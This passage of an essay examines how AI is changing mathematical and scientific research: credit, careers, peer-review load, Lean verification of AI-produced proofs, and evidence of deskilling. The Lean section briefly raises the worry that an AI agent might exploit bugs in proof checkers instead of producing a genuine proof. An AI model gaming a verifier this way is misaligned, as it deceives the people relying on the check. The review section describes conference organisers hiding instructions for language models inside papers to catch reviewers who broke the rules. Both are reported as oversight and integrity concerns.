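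Authors used AI far more often to solve problems than to formulate them. Of the 1,712 papers with a substantive use, 1,225 reported help with constructing a proof and 146 help with formulating a problem. The 1,712 papers contained 717 entries about named open problems, and the authors described 510 of these as fully solved. This fits the worry of Hao and colleagues that AI draws attention towards solving known problems and away from finding new ones. But it may also be a good division of labour, if mathematicians use the time they save to think up better questions. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* predicts that choosing problems will become one of the main limits on research, along with verification and attention. If so, researchers who choose problems well should eventually earn more credit.

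### Sharing unfinished ideas

Effects on sharing are harder to measure, because nobody can count the conversations that researchers decided not to have. Researchers have long had a reason to withhold partial results, which is that a rival could use them to finish the work first. That reason is stronger when the rival's AI agents might finish in days. The Navier–Stokes dispute and Tao's warning about rumours made this danger obvious to mathematicians in the autumn of 2026.

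A dispute among a few prominent people doesn't show how common secrecy has become. It could also lead researchers to do the opposite and post partial results early, to establish when they found them. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which Jin and colleagues cite, calls on mathematicians to preserve their norms of openness and attribution. Most would probably agree, but a mathematician who shares results still takes a risk if others don't do the same.

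### Careers and entry into the field

None of these studies observed hiring or promotion committees. The closest evidence comes from Hao and colleagues, who followed the careers of 2.3 million scientists. Junior researchers who used AI took an expected 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not. The study counted a paper's last-named author as its leader, so it measures who runs projects rather than who gets a permanent job.

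The career analysis also counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user. Someone who publishes a lot has more chances to be counted, which may be part of why AI users look more successful. Renault and colleagues found a similar problem in the work on language models. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage in papers and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it.

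A faster route to leadership only helps people who get a place on a team, and teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists. They averaged 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 on other teams, and 3.6 established scientists, compared with 4.0. Contaldi worries that one-author papers are increasing for a similar reason, with established researchers using agents for work they would once have given to students. But arXiv doesn't record career stage, so the extra solo papers could equally come from students who no longer need a senior colleague's help.

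Kusumegi and colleagues are more hopeful about entry into research. They suggest that language models could give outsiders the informal advice that well-connected researchers get from colleagues, such as how to design an experiment. This is a prediction, as is Contaldi's worry.

Figures on doctoral students don't settle the disagreement. Contaldi reports that doctoral admissions at major US research universities fell 15% for autumn 2026, but the main explanation is cuts in federal research funding, and nobody has examined whether AI contributed. Contaldi also cites a study of US science and engineering dissertations, in which the share of abstracts containing AI-generated text rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% in early 2026. Graduates whose abstracts contained such text were less likely to stay in academia. Relying on AI may have hurt their prospects, or students who already planned to leave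 may have seen less reason to write the abstract themselves.

Contaldi argues that, in the affected fields, publication counts from after late 2025 are no longer comparable with earlier ones, which is a more immediate problem for committees that count papers. A mathematician who wrote six papers in 2024 may well have done more than someone who wrote ten in 2026.

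## Who checks AI-produced science, and what do they gain by it?

Most people who check scientific papers gain very little by it. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that referees are unpaid, and that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work. AI has made papers much easier to produce, so there is more to check. Mathematicians can now leave part of the checking to a computer, but biologists and chemists mostly can't.

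### Four kinds of checking

A referee reads a paper before publication and advises an editor whether to accept it. Journals usually keep referees' names secret, so even an excellent report does nothing for their public reputation. Under the priority rule, researchers also earn little reward for replication, which is repeating a study to see whether the result holds up.

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. That work confirmed a known result and did not produce a new theorem. Some specialist journals do publish this kind of work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a project that included writing a formal statement of the Riemann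 hypothesis. The statement was already available when a proof arrived sixteen months later, but most people will remember who proved the hypothesis rather than who formalized it.

The fourth kind is exposition, or explaining a result so that others can understand it. It often turns up mistakes, because it is hard to explain a step that doesn't work. Readers are grateful for a good survey or textbook, but hiring committees usually care more about new theorems.

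### More papers to review

Submissions to the main machine-learning conferences have grown greatly. The table uses figures from Verma and from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which studied the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The count for ICLR 2027 comes from a social media post by the researcher Hiemstra (2026), not from the organisers.

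| Conference | Submissions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,538 in 2023 |
| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | About half as many the year before |
| ICLR 2027 | About 60,000 | More than in all earlier years combined |

Conference organisers have found reviewers partly by making reviewing compulsory. ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026 and required qualified authors to review other people's papers. AAAI tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 members. Compulsory reviewing gives authors a reason to finish a review, but not much reason to do it well.

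Some submissions should never have reached a reviewer. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists twenty papers sent to ICLR 2027 with blanks or notes admitting that results were missing or made up. One has the note "All values are simulated placeholder results" under its tables. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote these papers. According to the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), one of its editors invited the researchers behind ten submissions to discuss their work, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about it. These submissions aren't typical, because the journal was already about to reject all ten without review. TMLR now limits how many papers an author can submit each year.

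Many reviewers use AI too. For ICML 2026, the organisers put each reviewer under one of two rules. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues ran the reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It classified only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% of those under the looser rule.

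Reviewers admitted to less than this. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Under the looser rule, 36.5% said they had done something it prohibited, such as asking a model for a paper's weaknesses. Some people may not have admitted to it even in an anonymous survey, but Pangram may also have misclassified some reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written because a model had polished them.

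ICML's organisers also hid instructions for language models in the papers. This identified several hundred reviews whose writers had given the paper to a model against the rules, and the organisers rejected those reviewers' own submissions. A hidden instruction is better evidence than a detector's estimate, but a reviewer who spots it can easily remove it, so the real number of violations is probably much higher.

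ICML's two rules on reviewers' use of AI led to almost the same outcomes for authors. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one rule and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were nearly identical. These results are reassuring about limited AI help, but they don't show that a review written entirely by AI is as good as a human one, because the experiment compared two rules and many reviewers broke them.

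### How Lean checks a proof

AI's work is easiest to check in mathematics. To use Lean, a proof-checking program, somebody writes the theorem's statement as computer code, then the proof. Lean breaks the proof into very small steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each against fixed rules of logic. If there is a bad step anywhere in a million lines, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how persuasive the argument looks or who wrote it.

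Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have been writing since 2017. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. AI can now do most of the work of translating proofs into Lean. Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, compared with 20 work-years for the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

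People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is roughly that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Written in Lean for all natural numbers, this statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

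That mistake would come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

An expert can spot an error in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry that is famous for its long proof. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's version of the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had proved it. This is some evidence, because a badly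 wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean file for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

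Somebody also has to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Mathematicians who use Lean normally allow three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets you choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third treats objects as equal once you have grouped them as equivalent. An author could add a fourth axiom that assumes the theorem, and the code would still compile. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who checks the list can easily catch this.

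Mathematicians have started to organise this work. In August 2026, Tao announced in *Palomar* a registry for Lean proofs, meant to make it clearer whether the code proves what its authors claim without added axioms. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome that goal but warn that pursuing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read are an obvious danger because later proofs may depend on them.

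### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper that a referee could read. Eight days before its release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

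| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of Mathlib's statement, and both found an exact match |
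| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The first answer matters most, and it depended a lot on luck. The hypothesis is short to state, and people had written it down long before anyone had an AI proof to promote. The classification of finite simple groups lacked both advantages.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner had just created another checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never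 accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. It grew out of experiments he began in July while on leave from his job.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports similar results from MIT, where nanoda took less than half an hour.

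Both men checked Claude's proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent only ran the programs, and the kernels that accepted the proof are ordinary software, so Claude was not judging its own work. Rubinstein also published his scripts, so a sceptic can repeat the whole check without Claude.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The theorems are word for word the same. Rubinstein checked this version too, and six kernels accepted it. Sernau's team also posted a longer version, about 300,000 lines, that is meant to be easier to read.

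The certification acknowledges everyone who provided resources, and some of them will always be able to say they helped confirm the Riemann hypothesis. These rewards were enough to attract dozens of volunteers within a day. A lemma about graphs probably wouldn't attract as many people so quickly.

Checkers also need computers with enough memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he depended on the company whose work he was checking. The Riemann proof needed about 100 gigabytes, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Most laptops don't have that much memory, but many universities can provide it.

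### Who will explain the proof?

*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, argues that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing so. Early in his career, Thurston had proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He worked so fast that other mathematicians left the field because they thought he would soon solve the problems that remained.

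Thurston decided that he had given people theorems when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. They also needed "theorem-credits", and he was leaving them fewer to earn. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others joined in. He thought the profession would do better if it valued a wider range of work than being the first to prove a theorem.

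The Riemann proof is a much more extreme case of the same problem. No referee is going to read the written versions, which Alpöge said ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

People began trying to explain the proof almost at once. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is unfinished, because the whole argument depends on one inequality that it reduces to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, splits the argument into fourteen parts and marks what a computer has checked.

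Alpöge has the clearest reason to write a good explanation, since the Clay Mathematics Institute wants human understanding before it pays anyone. Others could benefit too. The theorem is so famous that whoever explains it best will get many invitations to speak, and someone who understands the method may use it to prove something new, which would earn credit in the ordinary way.

Ordinary AI proofs will probably fare much worse. A doctoral student could spend a year making sense of one of OpenAI's theorems and end up with a clear explanation of a result already credited to someone else. The priority rule also suits explanations badly, because most readers may understand only the second one.

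### Claims that need a laboratory

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so if an AI system predicts that a molecule will block an enzyme, somebody has to make the molecule and test it. The result may be hard to interpret, because a failed test might mean that the prediction was wrong or that the sample was contaminated.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also wanted more help verifying AI's output. These figures are self-reported, and several of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. However, Google has little reason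 to exaggerate the backlog.

A laboratory can find more useful molecules even as its backlog of untested ones grows. Suppose Omar's laboratory can test ten molecules a week. Without AI, he thinks of twelve a week, and one in twenty of those he tests works. With AI, he gets sixty a week, and one in five of those he tests works because the system ranks them well. His backlog now grows by fifty a week instead of two, but he finds two useful molecules a week instead of one every two weeks. The backlog becomes a problem if he publishes the untested molecules as discoveries.

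Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, as a chemist could by testing an answer at the bench.

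Checking AI-generated results is now the scarcest work in science, and the credit system makes the shortage worse by rewarding such work poorly. A researcher can put their name on a new molecule, but a colleague who spends three months showing that somebody else's molecule doesn't work may struggle to publish the result at all.

### Can AI do the checking?

One possible answer is AI itself. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal,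 who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

The largest trial of AI reviewing was at AAAI 2026, which added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI misread some equations and tables, wrote too much, and had trouble telling serious problems from small ones.

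AI can also be useful before submission. Of the theory-paper authors who responded to a survey about Google's feedback tool at ICML, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, according to ICLR (2026). Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, but authors can confirm whether a proof has a gap. Human reviewers did poorly in an earlier experiment described by Kim and colleagues, in which only one of 79 reviews caught an error that researchers had planted.

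AI reviewers are less convincing as judges of what matters. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that when 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. Training a model on the scientists' ratings helped a lot, which suggests that the weakness may not last.

Critics also complain that AI reviewers are inconsistent. A University of Auckland study ran AI reviewers ten times on each paper, and the most consistent model gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of papers, according to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*. That figure makes the model seem less consistent than it is, because a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give the same score ten times in a row for only about 57% of papers, if the runs were independent. Human reviewers also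 often disagree with one another.

Shared errors are a more serious problem than inconsistent scores. If each reviewer misses one serious error in ten, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may both miss nearly one in ten. There is little direct evidence of this. The closest is Evans's finding that older models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. That finding concerns ideas rather than errors, but models that produce similar ideas may well miss the same errors.

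Lean's developers deal with this problem by writing checkers separately, in different programming languages, and by proving that some of them are reliable. Nobody can yet prove that an AI reviewer is reliable. Authors can also run their paper through the same model before they submit it and keep rewriting until it reports no problems, which they can't do with an anonymous human referee.

Poor rewards put people off refereeing, but AI reviewers have the advantage of needing no credit. For now, conferences and journals are mostly adding AI reviews to human ones. TMLR gives every submission one AI review that covers only whether the work is sound, and AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 schedules an AI review alongside the human ones. Someone still has to read the AI's report and decide whether it is right, and they get no more credit for that than referees did before.

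## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Relying on AI probably weakens this skill in people who hand over work they are still learning to do. Experiments with programmers and school pupils support this, and one study suggests that experienced doctors may be affected too. Nobody has yet tested whether researchers who rely on AI get worse at checking research.

The worry depends on several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

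| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People learn to judge research by doing it | Experiments in programming and school mathematics support this, but none has tested researchers |
| Researchers do the work partly because it earns credit | Economic models assume it, and careers depend on credit |
| AI now does some of that work | Strong, especially in mathematics and programming |
| Doing the work without AI earns less credit than it used to | Likely where rivals use AI, but nobody has measured it |
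| Fewer people therefore acquire the judgement | Mostly prediction |

A mathematician who can't find the mistake in an AI's proof may have lost the skill through lack of practice, or may never have acquired it. Both are forms of deskilling. Another mathematician may have the skill but no longer use it because the AI is usually right. That is easier to fix, since they need a reason to look carefully rather than years of training.

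### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over if it failed. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so even an experienced operator may lose them after only watching the system. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

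Bainbridge thought the knowledge needed to deal with unfamiliar faults develops only through use and feedback. The operators of automated plants at the time had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have that experience, so the early success of automation could be misleading.

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator could tell which decisions to reject, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

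Some of this applies less to research, because a referee has weeks and can look things up, while a plant operator may have seconds to act. The point about later generations applies at least as well to research, since today's senior scientists learned their trade before AI could do it.

### Doctors who were already experts

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later did without it. The doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4%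 of patients in the earlier group and 22.4% in the later one.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. This was a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed over those months. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

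A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
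| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they were using AI. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their group.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also mention a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. People with decades of practice seem more likely to have got used to searching less thoroughly than to have lost their skill in three months. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may not have relied on AI enough to lose anything, since it never improved their results.

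### People who were still learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write full solutions. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and it scored about four points lower than the other group on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI (d = 0.74).

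The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is finding and explaining errors, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
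|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Still, the people who left the checking to AI did worst.

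More capable tools may make the problem worse. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students, including some doctoral students, to build a website for a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent group worked faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well (d above 0.8). When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, apparently because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for that difference, the agent group did worse.

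With the agent, students with weak backgrounds produced code as accurate as that of stronger students, but they still did worse on questions about the code. Anyone who judged only the finished website would give both groups equal credit, and the weaker students would have little reason to learn what they were missing.

The best-known school experiment is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the main results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

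| Chatbot | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints but not answers | 127% more | No difference |

The tutor prevented the harm, but it did not make pupils better at doing mathematics without it, despite their high practice scores. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. That is a bad sign for checking AI's work, because people who overrate their understanding are less likely to ask for help.

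These experiments lasted hours or weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a longer but observational study, followed 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice records had stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but those who had qualified for the leading student contests, which don't allow AI, did not. The study's explanation is that such contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. It could also be that very talented people improve however they practise.

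### The work that juniors learned on

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that much of a scientist's training is a by-product of work that a senior colleague needs done. A doctoral student searches the literature, writes code, cleans data and drafts sections of a paper, and in doing so gradually learns to tell whether an instrument is working normally and which odd results deserve a second look.

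AI makes it possible to prove a result without training a student. Suppose Ines would once have given a doctoral student a lemma that took three months to prove, with an hour of her help each week. An AI agent can now prove it overnight. If she wants only the lemma, the student is slower and more expensive. If she gives it to the student anyway, she spends her own time on the training, and a rival who used the agent may publish first.

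Formalization is a recent example of such work. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began working with the mathematician Maryna Viazovska to formalize her proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, and the project became the basis of a master's thesis. Now that AI can do most of this work, it is less clear why anyone but the student would need such a thesis.

Some researchers already see an incentive to use AI instead of training students. In *Taking a Pulse* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, one respondent expected to need less help from students because "it will take so much more time to teach them" than to do the work alone. Nine respondents raised the loss of research training without being specifically asked about it. According to LernerPython's *MIT just called for an educational revolution* (2026), an MIT committee has the same concern, that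 researchers will be tempted to use an agent instead of taking on a slower learner who makes mistakes. These are expectations and opinions, and none of these sources measured how much time supervisors now spend with students.

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of doctoral researchers' attitudes, notes that their tasks are meant to train them as well as produce research, so getting a faster or better result with AI is not evidence that they have learned. The study could not establish whether worries about learning explain which uses of AI they consider acceptable. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, warns that AI can make students seem fluent in mathematics even when what they write is wrong.

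### Are fewer people entering research?

There is little evidence that AI is the main reason for the 15% fall in US doctoral admissions found in a survey of 55 research universities. *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* (LaChance, 2026) quotes figures showing that international applications fell by 21% while domestic applications rose by 3%. If AI were putting students off research, domestic applications would probably have fallen too. The University of Virginia blamed uncertain funding for its fall in admissions (The Cavalier Daily, *Federal funding uncertainty sparks fewer admissions to University doctoral programs*, 2026). Directors of neuroscience programmes said that finding laboratories for new students was a major concern (The Transmitter, *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt*, 2026).

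The most suggestive case is Dartmouth College, which in November cancelled admissions to its mathematics doctorate for 2027–28. The programme normally takes seven to nine students a year. The college cited a review of the department, and D’Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, adds that Dartmouth is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. The Chinese outlet 封面新闻, in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), reported that an unnamed professor there gave falling federal support and the college's changed priorities as the main reasons, but also said that AI threatens the traditional way of training mathematicians. The professor estimated that each doctorate costs the college at least $500,000. There is no public evidence that Dartmouth's administrators questioned whether doctorates were worth funding if AI can prove theorems, though an administrator who has to save money might well do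 so. George Washington University had also paused its mathematics doctorate for a year, for financial reasons, and plans to offer funded places again.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* cites payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The gap is largest where people use AI to automate work rather than to help with it. The data cover the general labour market, so they don't show what is happening to junior research posts.

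Discouragement could do damage even if the jobs remain. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that talented students may hear that AI has finished mathematics and choose another field. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 24 mathematicians met at Harvard in September to recommend changes to doctoral programmes, so senior people are at least taking the problem seriously.

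A shortage of experts would take years to become obvious. Suppose 300 people can check a certain kind of proof, and each year ten retire and ten finish their training. If the number finishing drops to five a year, there will still be 250 experts after ten years and 150 after thirty. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that employers and AI companies can easily observe people using skills they already have, but have much less information about whether beginners are acquiring them. The paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

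### The case against worrying

The harm depends on how people use AI, which is a good reason for optimism. The programmers who asked for explanations learned far more than those who only asked for code, and took just a few minutes longer. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's skill also grew less when AI replaced their own reasoning. A student can ask an AI system to explain every step of a proof, and it will do so more patiently than most supervisors would.

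Some evidence from research courses suggests that using AI need not stop people from learning. *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (2026) found that students became better at research while doing more with AI, as they learned enough about the subject to evaluate its output. This doesn't show that AI helped, since students on a research course should improve anyway.

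However, competition may lead people to abandon good habits. Understanding the code took the programmers a few minutes, but understanding an agent's proof might take a student several months, and the student gets no credit for that time under the priority rule. People also find it hard to avoid using AI. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%.

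Earlier tools are another reason for optimism. Accountants stopped adding up columns by hand and spent more time on tax strategy. Calculators took over arithmetic without harming mathematics. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that schools accepted calculators but kept teaching arithmetic, and recommends that science students do experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly.

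*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) objects that a calculator does one narrow task, while AI can take over writing, forming hypotheses and analysing data, which make up most of a doctoral student's training. This objection seems right. When calculators took over arithmetic, people moved on to harder work that calculators couldn't do. It is not obvious what work students would move on to if their AI system is better than they are at every stage of the project.

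People may also keep practising because they like it. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported solving hard problems independently about as often when they used AI as before. But they also reported reading less documentation, stepping through code less often, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do.

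Checking a result may require different skills from discovering it. Someone can recognise a bad argument without being able to invent a good one, just as an editor can improve a novel without being able to write it. If so, universities could teach checking directly, and students would not need to spend years proving theorems that AI can prove quickly.

This is most convincing for mathematics with Lean, where people might learn to judge formal statements by reading and writing definitions. It is less convincing for laboratory work, where biologists probably learn to suspect contamination after contaminating a few samples themselves. A course on reviewing papers may not replace that experience. The debugging results also suggest that people learn to find errors partly by making them.

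### From clinics and classrooms to research

The colonoscopy studies show at most that experts may perform worse without AI during periods when they use it regularly. Looking for polyps is a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, and researchers could measure the results exactly. Judging a new proof or an unexpected measurement is slower and less repetitive, so a few months of relying on AI may weaken that skill less. But a decline would be harder to notice among referees, because clinics track doctors' detection rates and nobody records the errors referees miss.

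The programming experiments, particularly the one with agents, are closer to research because many scientists write code and some of the participants were doctoral students. But they lasted an hour or two, and the participants had little reason to care about the code afterwards. A doctoral student has several years to understand a thesis and must defend it to experts, which should make students more careful than the participants were. Those years may also give them many more chances to delegate, and someone who skips the basics in the first year will find it harder to judge an AI's work in the fourth.

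The exact size of the effect in schools carries over least well to research, because the pupils were solving standard problems for a test with a 2023 chatbot that often made mistakes. But good results with AI can probably hide how little someone has learned in research too, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Balepur and colleagues' students showed the same pattern. A supervisor who sees only a student's finished papers would have trouble noticing how little the student had learned.

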